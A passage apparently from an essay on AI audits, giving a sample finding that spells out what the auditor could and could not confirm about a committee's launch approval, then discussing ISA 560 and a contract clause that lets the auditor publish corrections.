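> The developer supplied all the internal records behind this finding. The auditor drew 30 meetings at random from the company's calendar and received minutes for 28. The developer said that staff had cancelled the other two, one of them scheduled for 11 March, but the auditor could not confirm this. The approval memo's history in the company's document system begins on 10 March. Three committee members confirmed the approval in separate interviews, but nobody outside the company could confirm it. The developer stated in writing that it had withheld no relevant minutes, which the auditor did not treat as sufficient evidence. The developer redacted two passages of this report, neither of which affects the conclusion.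 The evidence supports the conclusion that the committee approved the launch on 9 March. The auditor gives no conclusion on whether the approval was still in force on 12 March. These findings assume that the company's managers did not collude to deceive the auditor.

This is more useful than a general sentence such as "the auditor relied on information from management", because readers can see which part of the finding is weak and what evidence would strengthen it.

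The missing minutes may also turn up after publication. Under ISA 560, auditors need not keep looking once a company has issued its accounts. But if they learn of a fact that might have changed their report, they must discuss it with management and determine whether the accounts need correcting. If the accounts do need correcting and management will neither correct them nor warn the people who received them, the auditor must try to prevent further reliance on the report. The contract for an AI audit should let the auditor publish a correction, since the developer might otherwise keep citing a conclusion that the auditor no longer supports.
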